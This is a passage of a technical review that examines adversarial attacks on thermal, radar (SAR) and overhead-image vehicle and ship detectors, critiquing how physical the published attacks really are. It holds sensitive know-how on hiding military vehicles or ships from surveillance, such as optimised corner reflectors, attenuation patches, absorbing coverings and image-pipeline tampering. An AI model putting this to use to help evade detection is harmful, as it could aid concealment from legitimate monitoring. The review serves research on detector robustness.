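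Emissivity patterns have one advantage when seen from above, because a roof reflects the cold sky, which increases their contrast. Chen and colleagues measured a difference of only 2 to 3 °C between the two states of their panel. For small differences, this apparent gap is roughly the change in emissivity multiplied by the temperature difference between the panel and its surroundings. With a change of 0.32, the surroundings must have been only 6 to 9 degrees cooler than the panel. That is plausible for a panel on someone's chest, which mostly reflects walls and ground. If the panel lay flat on a 300 K roof under the 250 K sky, the same change would give a gap of about 14 degrees. Low cloud, a tree or a shelter over the car would remove most of that gap.

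Few tests come close to an overhead view. Chen and colleagues photographed people from 45 and 60 degrees above and report that the patch kept working, but give no separate success rate for those angles. Wei, Yu and Huang attacked a detector designed for vehicles in aerial images, and their insulating patch hid the vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames, or 92.8%. Their paper doesn't give the camera height, so this result can't be taken as direct evidence that the attack works from above. Zhu and colleagues write in the car-sticker paper that the vehicles were models and the attack worked only from a level view. A model has no engine, and its body heats and cools differently from a real car's.

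The choice of images raises a further doubt about that test. For the aerial task, Wei and colleagues cite the VEDAI dataset, whose infrared channel is near-infrared, which records reflected sunlight just beyond visible red rather than heat. If the detector was trained on those images, it had not been exposed to vehicles' thermal patterns before the test, which could have made it easier to fool.

*AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses overhead images, but it edits the image files and targets networks that classify scenes or describe them in words. The attack adds a pattern resembling turbulent warm air to the entire image, changing each pixel by up to 100 levels out of 255. This changed the predicted scene in 48.5% of cases on average across five classifiers. Simulated sensor drift of the same maximum strength changed it in 27.7%, which is more than half the effect without any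 turbulence pattern. Some of the language models that describe scenes became more confident and described the added pattern as real temperature differences.

It is also unclear how many of the images were thermal. Su and colleagues took images from five public remote sensing collections and removed those whose file names or metadata marked them as colour, but colour photographs without such labels may have remained. The experiment shows that strong, smooth changes in brightness can mislead these networks, but it provides little evidence about heat and none about whether a detector would miss a vehicle.

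## How can reflections mislead a network that reads radar images?

To change a radar image, an attacker has to change the echoes, either by adding strongly reflecting objects or by altering how the vehicle reflects. In simulations, both methods have made networks misidentify vehicles. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, found no attack validated with a real radar in flight. Most of the research concerns automatic target recognition (ATR), not detection.

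### Why one pixel cannot change alone

With a printed sheet, an attacker can darken one square and leave its neighbours as they were. Radar doesn't allow this, because of the way the processor builds each pixel. An echo has a strength and a phase, which is its position in the wave's cycle when it reaches the antenna. The processor adds the echoes together, phases included, and the finished image normally shows only the magnitude of the sum:

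pixel(x, y) = | Σ aₖ · exp(−j4πRₖ/λ) · h(x − xₖ, y − yₖ) |

Here aₖ is the strength of echo k, Rₖ is the distance from its source to the antenna, and λ is the wavelength. j is the square root of −1, which lets engineers write strength and phase as a single complex number. The function h describes how the processor spreads one point over the image.

Suppose a pixel contains two echoes with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. Its value is 1.1 if they arrive in step and 0.1 if they arrive half a cycle apart. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, moving one reflector 8 mm farther from the antenna switches between the two, because the wave travels the extra distance twice. To set a pixel to a chosen value, the attacker would need that precision for every reflector that contributes to it.

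The function h has a bright centre surrounded by weaker ripples, so every change in the scene spreads across neighbouring pixels. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) added simulated reflecting objects to radar images of 88 × 88 pixels. On average, about 50 pixels held 99% of the energy from one object. An attacker can move this group of pixels or make it brighter, but cannot set each pixel's value separately.

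Very faint pixel noise is also easy to filter out. In the same tests, a digital attack designed to find the smallest change that would fool the network succeeded 99.8% of the time, but only 1.1% of the time after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The success rate of two simulated reflecting objects fell from 77.1% to 56.5%. But a digital attack that made larger changes, grouped together on the vehicle, still succeeded 74.2% of the time after filtering, so a change that survives a filter isn't necessarily physically possible.

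### A formula for a single echo

At high radar frequencies, a vehicle's echo is close to the sum of the echoes from separate points and edges, its scattering centres. The attributed scattering centre model gives the echo of each one at frequency f and viewing angle φ:

E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)] · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

The radar's centre frequency is f₀, the speed of light is c, and sinc(u) means sin(u)/u. The other symbols describe the scattering centre.

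| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Strength of the echo |
| x, y | Position along the radar's line of sight and across it |
| α | How the strength changes with frequency, from −1 for a diffracting corner to 1 for plates that meet at right angles |
| L | Length, which is zero for a point |
| φ̄ | Direction that a long scatterer faces |
| γ | How the echo of a point changes with viewing angle |

The position appears only in the phase, and the processor recovers it by comparing phases over many frequencies and angles. The length matters because a long edge reflects most strongly at right angles to its length. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, the echo of a 1 m edge falls to zero when the radar is 0.9 degrees off that direction. α hardly affects the image, because the radar behind most of these experiments used a band only 0.59 GHz wide around 9.6 GHz. Even with α = 1, the echo's strength varies by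 only 3% either way across that band. Peng and colleagues changed α after computing their attacks, and the success rate stayed the same.

To turn the formula into an image, a program evaluates it over a grid of frequencies and angles, weakens the values near the edges of the grid to reduce the ripples, applies an inverse Fourier transform and takes the magnitude. Each step is differentiable, so the program can optimise the position, strength and length of a scattering centre in the same way as the colours of a patch.

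### Searching for harmful echoes

Peng and colleagues call their method the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA). For each radar image, it works as follows:

1. The program creates 100 candidate sets of one, two or three scatterers, at random places on the vehicle or in its radar shadow.
2. It computes an image of each set and adds it to the original image.
3. It finds how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error.
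4. It moves the parameters in the direction that increases the error, by steps of random size. If a step fails to increase the error, the program still accepts it about half the time, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. It stops after 90 rounds, or earlier if a candidate brings the network's confidence in the correct name below 10%.

The scatterers can be no brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle. The white-box attack fits them to one image at a time, which is much easier than making one pattern that works on many images.

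The images come from MSTAR, a collection that two US military research agencies created in the 1990s. It shows ten types of military vehicle, each centred in a 128 × 128 pixel image. Peng and colleagues trained eight networks on 2,747 images that the radar took looking 17 degrees below the horizontal. They then attacked 1,000 images taken at 15 degrees that all eight networks had classified correctly. One scatterer caused misclassification in 53.7% of cases on average, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%. With three scatterers, the rate ranged from 74.8% for MobileNetV2 to 93.0% for AlexNet.

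The scatterers' position mattered a good deal. In a smaller test on 100 images, a single scatterer succeeded 45.6% of the time when the search started on the vehicle or in its shadow, but only 20.9% of the time when it started elsewhere on the ground.

The first of two problems with calling this physical is how the program combines the images. Peng and colleagues argue that adding images is equivalent to adding radar signals, because the Fourier transform is linear. That is true of complex images, but the program adds magnitudes, which contain no phase. Echoes with magnitudes of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore always add up to 1.1, so an added scatterer can only brighten a pixel, whereas a real one might darken it.

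The other problem is the vehicle's radar shadow, which is about 8.6 m long for a vehicle 2.3 m tall seen from 15 degrees above the horizontal. An object close behind the vehicle gets almost no radar signal, so it returns almost no echo. Unfortunately for the attacker, the shadow is also where adding magnitudes is most accurate, since there is hardly any existing echo to interfere with the new one.

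### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) address the shadow problem by requiring every scatterer to stay on the vehicle. This also helps when the radar comes from another direction, which shifts the shadow, and when the vehicle moves, because the scatterers move with it.

The researchers add a position score to the quantity that the search maximises:

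S(x, y) = min( Σ exp(−dₖ²/2σ²), S_max )

Here dₖ is the distance from the scatterer to pixel k of the vehicle, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. When the scatterer is anywhere on the vehicle, the sum exceeds the cap S_max, so the score is constant and only the network's error guides the search. If the scatterer moves off the vehicle, its score drops and the program moves it back.

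Ye and colleagues tested this on 100 MSTAR images and nine networks, and report higher success rates than SMGAA. They give those rates only in a bar chart, and the comparison strongly favours their own method because they removed all of SMGAA's scatterers that lay off the vehicle before scoring it. SMGAA had placed those scatterers where they made the attack effective, so it did badly without them.

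A later paper from the same group, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), allows a fairer comparison. It gives accuracy figures for the on-vehicle attack against three networks, two of which share their basic design with networks in the SMGAA tests. The table shows the percentage of MSTAR images that each network still identified correctly.

| Network | Scatterers | SMGAA, vehicle or shadow | On the vehicle only |
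|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 1 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| AConvNet | 2 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| AConvNet | 3 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 32.7 | 41.7 |
| AlexNet | 2 | 12.6 | 22.2 |
| AlexNet | 3 | 7.0 | 17.1 |

For AConvNet, a small network designed for MSTAR, the restriction makes almost no difference once there are two or three scatterers. For AlexNet, it weakens the attack but leaves it very effective. The comparison is approximate because the test images differ and the later paper uses Bayesian versions of the networks, which average the outputs of many slightly different copies. Still, the results suggest that SMGAA did not depend on placing scatterers at impossible positions in the shadow.

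But the magnitude problem is worse for the on-vehicle attack, because it also adds the scatterers' image to the finished one, and does so where the existing echoes are strongest. With real objects, interference could make those pixels brighter or darker, and these results don't show how many of the wrong labels would remain.

### Changing how the vehicle reflects

Instead of adding objects, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, change the surface of the vehicle. They start with a 3-D model made of thousands of small facets. For each facet, the program mixes the vehicle's reflection coefficient F with that of the surrounding ground:

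F′ = (1 − b) · F(vehicle) + b · F(ground)

It does the same for a second coefficient, which controls how much the facet scatters in all directions. The attack chooses the share b for each facet to make the network misidentify the vehicle. Because the changes mostly weaken the vehicle's echoes, the attack is closer to camouflage than to adding bright points.

The RaySAR simulator forms the image by tracing rays from the radar to the 3D model and back, including bounces between surfaces. The program cannot compute gradients through the simulator, so it changes a twentieth of the facets slightly, renders the images again and measures the change in the network's error. It repeats this for 25 passes over the 3D model.

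The same set of coefficients has to fool a network from 36 directions, 10 degrees apart, which is much more realistic than fooling it in a single image. The table gives the percentage of those views that one network, ResNet50, still classified correctly.

| Vehicle | Random coefficients | Optimised coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 self-propelled gun | 88.9 | 2.8 |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 100 | 0 |
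| BTR-60 troop carrier | 100 | 100 |
| T-72 tank | 100 | 16.7 |
| ZIL-131 truck | 100 | 13.9 |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 100 | 80.6 |

The optimisation matters, but the results vary widely between vehicles. Cui and colleagues suggest that the BTR-60 looks too different from the other vehicles for the network to confuse it with them. If so, success depends partly on which other vehicles are in the collection. The attack on the T-72 succeeded in between 16.7% and 100% of views, depending on which of ten networks it was tested against.

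The attack's success also depended on the viewing direction. The researchers rendered the altered T-72 from 360 directions, one degree apart, and averaged the results over the ten networks. The attack succeeded in 84.2% of views between 0 and 59 degrees, but in only 48.0% between 120 and 179 degrees.

Cui and colleagues call attacks that add scattering centres to an image "pseudo physics" and describe their own as real physics. Their criticism of the earlier work is fair, but they overstate the realism of their own. They trained and tested their networks on simulated images, and RaySAR approximates radar echoes with formulas from optics. Their method also chooses coefficients without checking whether any coating could produce them. A uniformly darker vehicle would have been a tougher comparison than random coefficients, because the researchers suspect that the attack works by changing the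 contrast between vehicle and background.

### An attacker without the radar's images

Attackers may know their own vehicles well but have no images from the radar they want to evade. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*. Their attacker simulates radar images of the vehicles, trains a substitute network on them, computes an attack on that network, and then uses it against networks trained on measured images.

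The tests used SAMPLE, which has 1,345 measured images of ten vehicle types, each paired with a simulated image from the same viewing angle. Most of the tests added faint pixel noise. On average, this noise fooled other networks 51.9% of the time when the substitute network was trained on measured images and 25.0% of the time when it was trained on simulated ones.

To narrow the gap, Peng and colleagues adjusted the substitute network before computing the attack. They retrained it so that the pixel changes most likely to mislead it stayed similar when they added random noise to the image, then tuned two settings of its structure with the same goal. This raised the success rate of the pixel noise to 47.4%, almost as high as with measured images.

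They also tried three scatterers from SMGAA on 100 images. These are the success rates against four networks, in per cent:

| Substitute network | AConvNet | ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated images | 31 | 28 | 21 | 25 | 26.25 |
| With the adjustments | 40 | 35 | 28 | 38 | 35.25 |

These rates are far below the 87.2% that three scatterers achieved when the attacker knew the network. Most of the drop seems to come from not knowing the target network, rather than from lacking measured images. In the 2022 tests on MSTAR, scatterers computed on one network fooled another only 25.7% of the time on average, even though both were trained on measured images. The similar figures could be a coincidence, since the collections and networks differ.

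Even the 35.25% rate is for an attacker who knows the direction from which the radar will view the target, because each simulated image matches a measured one. The target networks had also been trained on every measured image in the collection, including the ones under attack, so the rates could differ on new images.

### Corner reflectors

The scatterers in these attacks exist only in a formula. The most similar real object is the trihedral corner reflector, which has three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar wave that bounces off all three plates goes back in the direction it came from. Radar engineers use these reflectors to calibrate their instruments, and sailors use them to make small boats visible on radar.

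Radar cross-section measures how strong an echo is. It is the area that would have to intercept the wave and scatter it equally in all directions to produce the same echo. A flat plate of area S facing the antenna has a cross-section of 4πS²/λ². Seen along its axis, a corner made of square plates with edge a acts like a flat plate of area √3a², which gives

σ = 12πa⁴/λ²

A reflector with 0.3 m edges has a radar cross-section (σ) of about 340 m² at a wavelength of 3 cm, although its effective opening is only 0.16 m². Doubling the edge length makes the echo 16 times as strong.

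A single flat plate with the same edge length has a cross-section of 113 m², but its echo falls to zero when it turns about 3 degrees away from the antenna. The corner reflector stays bright over a much wider range of angles because the three bounces send the signal back toward the radar even when the reflector is turned. Its echo is strongest along its axis, weakens to either side, and is negligible once the radar moves outside the 90-degree angle between the two upright plates.

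Lemeire and colleagues build this behaviour into their attack, SAIPAS. Earlier attacks with simulated reflectors assumed that the attacker knows where the radar will be and can point every reflector straight at it. SAIPAS drops that assumption and spaces the reflectors' directions evenly around the circle, so that with four of them, one usually faces the radar. A search program then chooses the reflectors' positions and tilts to increase the network's average error over many viewing directions. The calculation follows the wave along 15 possible paths between the plates and passes the resulting signal through a full simulation of the radar processor.

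On MSTAR images, four reflectors with 0.3 m edges made AConvNet misidentify the vehicle in 69.1% of cases. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors, which leave gaps in the coverage, and 82.2% with eight. When the researchers kept the even spacing but chose everything else at random, four reflectors succeeded only 7.4% of the time. This control, the best in the radar experiments, shows that a few bright points near a vehicle are not enough to confuse the network. Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, likewise report that adding corner reflectors misled a network in only 12.2% of cases. Changing the roughness of the reflectors' surfaces raised that to 85.6%.

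The 69.1% figure depends on an assumed brightness for the reflectors. MSTAR stores brightness on a relative scale, so Lemeire and colleagues could not calculate how bright a 340 m² reflector would look beside a tank. Instead, they set its peak to half the brightness of a typical vehicle's brightest pixel. The published formula also adds the reflectors' image to the vehicle's without accounting for one blocking the other. From some directions, a reflector on the ground would be in the vehicle's shadow and contribute nothing to the image.

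### From naming a vehicle to finding it

In all of these experiments, the network must choose from a fixed set of vehicle names and has no option for "nothing there". In one example, SMGAA made AConvNet classify a self-propelled gun as a tank with 97.4% confidence. That counts as a success, but an operator looking for armoured vehicles would still have been shown one. The attacker also has little control over the false name, since Peng and colleagues found that each type of vehicle was mostly misclassified as one of the same two to five others.

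Adding reflectors may be a poor way to hide a vehicle from a detector. A detector learns to recognize vehicles as clusters of bright points on darker ground, so more bright points could raise its confidence that a vehicle is there. Reflectors seem better suited to causing false alarms. Weakening the vehicle's own echoes, as Cui and colleagues do, is a more plausible way to hide it, but they tested only whether the network classified the vehicle correctly, not whether it detected it. Other researchers have attacked SAR detectors directly.

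Some of the success may also come from how researchers scale the small images, usually so that the brightest pixel in each has the value 1. If a scatterer is brighter than anything on the vehicle, this scaling darkens the vehicle. When Peng and colleagues let a single scatterer exceed the vehicle's brightest point by 1.5 decibels, the attack's average success rate rose from 45.6% to 79.3%. In a scene several kilometres wide, a building or bridge is probably brighter than both the scatterer and the vehicle, so the scatterer would no longer affect the scaling.

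Another weakness of MSTAR as a test of recognition, as Lemeire and colleagues note, is that all the images of one vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles. A network can therefore learn to associate the ground with a particular vehicle, which makes its accuracy of 98% or 99% less impressive. A detector that has to search unfamiliar ground cannot rely on this association, and it might use quite different features of the vehicle from the ones these attacks disturb.

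## Have radar attacks reached detectors and real sensors?

Radar attacks have reached detectors, but only in edited image files. They do not seem to have reached real sensors. In late 2025, Lemeire and colleagues wrote that every evaluation in the field was still a simulation.

### Searching a scene instead of naming a vehicle

The classifiers in the MSTAR experiments receive a small image with a vehicle in the middle. MSTAR does not include vehicle outlines, so Lemeire and colleagues had to estimate them. They could not draw a box around the brightest area, because only the side facing the radar returns a strong echo. A detector has to find such partial shapes in a scene that is mostly empty.

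Speckle makes this harder. In an unsmoothed radar image of uniform ground or calm sea, the chance that a pixel's energy exceeds k times the average is

P = e⁻ᵏ

A scene 10 km square with 1 m pixels has 100 million pixels. If their speckle is independent, then even in a scene with no ships, about 4,500 pixels will be more than ten times as bright as the average, and about 30 will be more than fifteen times as bright. A detector therefore can't rely on single bright pixels and has to look for clusters with a plausible size and shape.

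Speckle is a problem for the attacker too. An attack fitted to one stored image can exploit the exact speckle in that image, but a radar passing on a slightly different track records different speckle. Speckle also makes a faint adversarial pattern hard to detect. To detect a 10% change in average brightness at even one standard deviation, the network would have to combine about 100 independent pixels, more than a small boat covers.

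The background also varies. *Remote Sensing of Target Object Detection and Identification II* (Tripicchio, 2024) lists speckle and the varied sizes and headings of ships among the main difficulties in detecting them in SAR images, and describes a detector designed to handle echoes from land near the shore. An adversarial patch that works on open water may fail beside a quay, and one sized for a tanker is too large for a fishing boat.

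Classifiers can avoid much of this by learning the background. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which fools radar classifiers by warping the input images, includes an attention map in which the network gives more weight to the ground than to the vehicle. Attention maps are weak evidence, but this one fits the earlier criticism that MSTAR shows each vehicle type in a single place.

An attacker can also try to make a detector raise false alarms, which isn't possible with a classifier that must always name a vehicle. False alarms can make the real ships hard to pick out in the detector's output.

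A false ship that deceives a network may still look wrong in the radar signal. Tripicchio distinguishes ships from groups of corner reflectors by passing the echoes through a deliberately mismatched filter, which accentuates differences in how the bright points of each are spread. The method works less well in noise, and the paper lists validation with real-world data as future work, so the evidence for this kind of check is no more advanced than that for the attacks.

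### A patch that darkens ships

The Adversarial Attenuation Patch, which Zhang, Qin and Wang published in 2026, attacks ship detectors directly. Most patches replace pixels or add brightness. This one takes brightness away:

new brightness = old brightness − patch

The program optimises the patch to make the detector fail while limiting the patch's total energy, so that the change stays faint.

Darkening makes sense as a way to hide a ship, since ships appear as bright clusters on dark water. One detector that Tripicchio describes uses a ship's scattering points to choose its training samples and learn the ship's shape. It may fail when the ship is small or its echoes are too weak to provide enough points, which supports the case for darkening.

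Zhang, Qin and Wang tested the patch on 100 ship images. It reduced the mAP of the detector YOLOv5-M from 97.9% to 37.2% at an overlap threshold of 50%, while the best rival patch reduced it only to 64.0%. With the new patch, the detector missed 41% of ships and raised about one false alarm per image.

These figures suggest that hiding ships was only part of the effect. If the detector had found 59% of the ships with no false alarms, its score would have been about 59%. Much of the further drop to 37.2% probably comes from false alarms that the detector ranked above real ships, and from boxes that fitted badly. For someone trying to hide a ship, the 41% of ships missed matters more than the score. False alarms near the patch could even work against them by leading the operator to the right piece of sea.

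The comparison with the rival patches is unfair because the researchers used the true labels to place their own patch but placed the others at random. In a hypothetical image 640 pixels wide, a patch 60 pixels wide placed at random touches a given ship 40 pixels wide only about 3% of the time. Attackers can reasonably be assumed to know where their own ship is, but the rival patches should then have been placed with the same knowledge. The gap between 37.2% and 64.0% could come from a better pattern, a better position or both.

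The paper's clean scores also differ between the text and the table, which makes the exact size of the drop uncertain but does not affect the comparison between patches. The paper reports that the patch transfers well to other detectors.

Zhang, Qin and Wang emphasize keeping the patch faint, which may be difficult with radar. According to *SRAW-Attack*, SAR images contain so little information that an attack often has to make more visible changes than it would in a photograph. But Lemeire and colleagues argue that visibility matters less in radar, because people find the images hard to read and depend on the software. They are probably right about hiding a ship if the operator checks only what the detector flags, but an analyst who goes through the whole image might still notice a dark patch.

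### Can a signal subtract brightness?

The paper presents the patch as suitable for physical use because it resembles electronic jamming, in which a transmitter sends signals to interfere with a radar. But the researchers subtracted numbers from the brightness of finished images, which a real signal can't do directly, and they didn't transmit any signals.

To cancel a ship's echo in a pixel, a transmitter would have to add a signal that is as strong as the echo and exactly out of step with it. If the strengths match but the phase is wrong by an angle φ, the remaining amplitude, as a share of the original, is

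| 1 − exp(jφ) | = 2 · sin(φ/2)

and the remaining energy is the square of that.

| Phase error | Amplitude left | Energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 10° | 17% | 3% |
| 30° | 52% | 27% |
| 60° | 100% | 100% |
| 90° | 141% | 200% |
| 180° | 200% | 400% |

A phase error of 30 degrees leaves just over half the amplitude. At 60 degrees the ship's brightness is unchanged, and larger errors make it brighter. A signal with a random phase would darken the pixel only a third of the time and would double its energy on average, so ordinary interference is more likely to brighten a ship than to hide it.

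At a radar wavelength of 3.1 cm, a reflecting surface needs to shift by only 1.3 mm relative to the transmitter to change the phase of its echo by thirty degrees. A ship also has many reflecting points spread over tens of metres, and each returns an echo with its own phase, which changes as the radar moves. Cancelling one echo would leave the others in place. These problems don't prove that the attack is impossible, but subtracting a patch from an image file assumes that the attacker has already solved them.

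A covering that absorbs radar waves would avoid the phase problem, since it weakens the echo instead of cancelling it. But it can only reduce the ship's own echo, so it could not reproduce a patch that also darkens the water around the hull. It also might not produce the pattern that the program found.

Other researchers have simulated attacks on the radar signal itself, though against classifiers rather than detectors. Lemeire and colleagues describe one, SAR-PeGA, that changes the phase of the reflected signal so that the processed image comes close to a digitally perturbed one. Another uses panels that electronically change how they reflect the signal. In both cases, the researchers calculate how the altered echoes would pass through the radar's processing, which is a more demanding test than editing the final image. Lemeire and colleagues consider the panels an immature technology.

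### What counts as physical

Ruan and colleagues argue in their 2024 survey that many attacks described as physical are only "pseudo-physical". They divide radar imaging into six stages, from the transmitted pulse to the finished image. A physical attack changes how the target responds or alters the echo on its way back. A digital attack changes only the finished image. Attacks that use simulated scattering centres also change only the finished image, even though their formulas come from radar physics.

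By this test, the Adversarial Attenuation Patch is not a physical attack. Ruan and colleagues published their survey before it appeared, but they classify earlier attacks on SAR detectors as digital too. These include RaLP, which inserts a patch, and methods that follow the detector's gradients.

The scheme is useful, but it classes attacks as "physical" by the stage at which the change enters, whether or not anyone has measured the result. A change to a 3-D model inside a simulator therefore counts as physical. This is perhaps unsurprising, since Cui, a co-author of the survey, also led the earlier study that altered vehicle surfaces in the RaySAR simulator. The survey discusses practical implementations only as future work.

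*SAR-PATT* (2024) shows how far the word can stretch. Its abstract reports an average success rate of up to 97.87% "in the physical world", and that world is RaySAR. The method works in two stages:

1. The simulator traces radar rays to a 3-D vehicle and records a list of scattering points, each with a position and a brightness. The program adjusts the brightness values until a classifier gives the wrong name, while keeping the changes small and dropping those that matter least.
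2. It finds the triangle of the vehicle's surface that each altered point belongs to. It then searches for the scattering coefficient, between 0 and 1, that would give the triangle the desired brightness, and renders the vehicle again.

The paper calls the first stage digital and the second physical. The attack is less effective in the second stage because a large triangle may contain several scattering points that need different values, and the program uses only the point that changed most. The average success rate over six classifiers fell from 99.02% to 97.87% for a model car and from 77.14% to 67.02% for a jeep.

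The researchers point out that the jeep model had the fewest triangles and the car model the most. The success rate therefore depends partly on how finely each computer model was divided into triangles, which makes it weak evidence about a real jeep. They also used no baseline, because existing attacks change the image directly and theirs does not, so their experiments test whether the attack is feasible, not how strong it is. Without a control such as random coefficients, it is hard to tell how much the optimisation contributed.

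The viewing direction is a bigger problem. The vehicle in *SAR-PATT* appears to get a new surface for every view, since the algorithm takes a single radar position as input and produces a surface for that position. The paper reports similar success from different angles and calls the attack robust, but it leaves attacks that work from several views to future work. Cui and colleagues' earlier attack had to make one surface work from 36 directions, which is much closer to what a real vehicle would need.

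The three vehicles under attack were simulated too. The researchers added them to ten categories of measured MSTAR images and trained the classifiers on the mixture. They suggest that radar absorbers and reflectors could reproduce the altered surface in reality, but they did not build one.

The table compares the main radar attacks by what the researchers measured and what they calculated.

| Attack | Network's task | Images attacked | How the change was made |
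|---|---|---|---|
| SMGAA | Naming vehicles | Measured | Calculated scatterers added to the image |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Naming vehicles | Measured | Calculated reflector echoes, processed and added to the image |
| Cui and colleagues | Naming vehicles | Simulated | Altered 3-D model |
| *SAR-PATT* | Naming vehicles | Simulated | Altered 3-D model |
| Adversarial Attenuation Patch | Detecting ships | Stored ship images | Brightness subtracted from the image |

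None of these attacks involved a real object in front of a radar, either outdoors or in a test chamber. SAIPAS, Lemeire and colleagues' attack with corner reflectors, has the strongest link to measurement. It uses a formula for the reflectors' echoes that agrees closely with real measurements, so the calculated echo of a single reflector is probably about right. But the paper only calculates how that echo would combine with those of a real vehicle and what the network would then do.

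### How much a simulation gets wrong

Nobody yet knows how much of a simulated attack's effect would carry over to a real radar image, but Peng and colleagues' 2024 work with pairs of measured and simulated images gives a rough idea. If the simulator captured everything that affects a network's output, an attack computed with the simulated images should work just as well on the measured ones.

Attacks computed with measured radar images reached a best average success rate of about 80% against eleven networks, compared with only about 40% for attacks computed with simulated images. The attacks added faint noise that changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. Peng and colleagues attribute the mismatch between simulated and measured images to limits in the electromagnetic calculations, data processing and image formation method.

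A physical attack designed in a simulator could easily lose more than that. This experiment added the noise to the measured images digitally, exactly as designed. A real surface or reflector would add a second source of error, because the radar might not record the change as the simulator predicted. But simulation errors might affect a few strong reflectors less than they affect faint noise, and the experiment does not show which effect is larger.

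It is a little surprising that nobody has published a test of optimised reflectors around a real vehicle against a detector running on satellite radar images. Radar data are expensive and often confidential, as Lemeire and colleagues note, and armed forces may have unpublished results. But two companies alone, ICEYE and Capella Space, operated 55 radar satellites in mid-2025. A useful first experiment would image the same vehicle on several passes with optimised reflectors, with identical reflectors in random positions, and with none, then run a detector over the whole scene.

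## How much access and knowledge does an attacker need?

Most of these attacks make at least one generous assumption, either that the attacker can edit the image file or that they have a copy of the detector. An attacker can have one of these advantages without the other. An intruder in an image archive may not know which detector will process the images, while someone who parks a truck under a printed sheet may have downloaded the detector that will look for it.

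*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes a "grey-box" attack, between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker has some of the detector's internal information. The table gives examples of who might plausibly have each kind of access.

| What the attacker has | Can edit the image file | Can change only the scene |
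|---|---|---|
| The detector's parameters | An employee of the organisation that runs the detector | A vehicle's owner, if the detector is open-source |
| The detector's outputs | An intruder in an image archive who also has an account with the detection service | A customer of the detection service |
| Neither | An intruder in an image archive | Most people with something to hide |

### Editing the file

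An image usually passes from the sensor through a ground station, processing software and storage, and sometimes a reseller, before it reaches the detector. Anyone who works at one of these points or breaks into it could alter the file. Processing software is a convenient place to do this because it already changes every pixel. Mei and colleagues describe attacks that hide the disturbance in pan-sharpening, a routine step that merges a sharp grey image with a coarser colour one. The owner of an image could also alter it before publishing to stop others from searching it automatically.

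But an intruder with this much access could simply paint over an aircraft in the image or replace the image with an older one. A nearly invisible change is useful mainly when a person will also look at the image and would notice that the aircraft was missing.

The Threatening Patch Attack, by Sun and colleagues, divides each object's bounding box into small cells, blanks out one cell at a time, and measures how much the detector's confidence and the position of its predicted box change. It then alters the pixels in about half of the cells, choosing those with the largest effect, by at most 10 levels out of 255. This lowers the detector's confidence and pushes the predicted box away until it no longer overlaps the original one.

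Sun and colleagues tested this on 2,000 images from DIOR, a public collection of overhead images with 20 kinds of object. Changing about 6% of the pixels cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 88.3% to 47.8% and YOLOv4's from 89.5% to 20.3%. YOLOv4's recall fell from 90.0% to 20.2%, so the attack hid most objects from it. The choice of cells mattered less than the method's description suggests, since changing randomly chosen cells still cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 52.8%.

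*An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation* (Dai, 2024) alters the whole image, but by at most 6 levels per pixel. The attack takes ten small steps, each in the direction that increases the detector's error. An added term distorts the predicted boxes by stretching their long sides and shrinking their short ones. On NWPU VHR-10, YOLOv4's mAP fell from 89.5% to 0.8%, and a small YOLOv5 network's fell from 90.4% to 6.6%.

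The new term contributed little to the attack's success. Ten steps without it already cut YOLOv4's score to 3.1%, and Dai chose the term's weight by trying many values on the test images. The term also weakened the attack on closely parked vehicles, where AP rose from 0.3% to 2.2%. A distorted box could overlap a neighboring vehicle and count as a correct detection of that vehicle.

Dai's attack also cut YOLOv4's mAP on DIOR from 71.7% to about 2%. A very weak change to the whole image may therefore do more damage than a slightly stronger change to 6% of it, although the two studies trained their networks separately and used different test images. *CamoNet* (2023), by contrast, describes an attack that changes only the more influential pixels inside the objects' boxes, on the grounds that changing the background rarely helps. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Lian and colleagues' background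 patterns, which hid model aircraft without covering them, but restricting the changes does make them harder to see.

These pixel changes would not work on a printed sheet, because six levels are 2.4% of the brightness range and a printer's colour errors or a passing cloud can easily change a pixel by more. Sun et al. and Dai also assume that the attacker knows the detector's parameters, and neither tests whether the altered images fool a different detector.

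*FFA* (Foreground Feature Approximation, 2024) describes a digital attack meant to transfer to other detectors. Many detectors begin with the same kind of network, called a backbone, which turns the image into simpler features such as edges and textures. The attack overlays ten images to make a mixed background with no recognisable objects, then alters the pixels of each real object until its features resemble those of that background. It can also make an object's features resemble those of a different object, which the researchers used to make detectors label aircraft as basketball courts.

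The paper reports that its attack transfers better than rival attacks across seven detectors, though it is slower and makes more visible changes than its closest rival. But all seven detectors use the same backbone, ResNet50, which is the part the attack targets. Good transfer between them is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how well the attack would transfer to detectors with other backbones.

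### Fog and cloud made to order

Some researchers disguise changes to the file as weather. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, present FogFool, which blends an image with computed fog:

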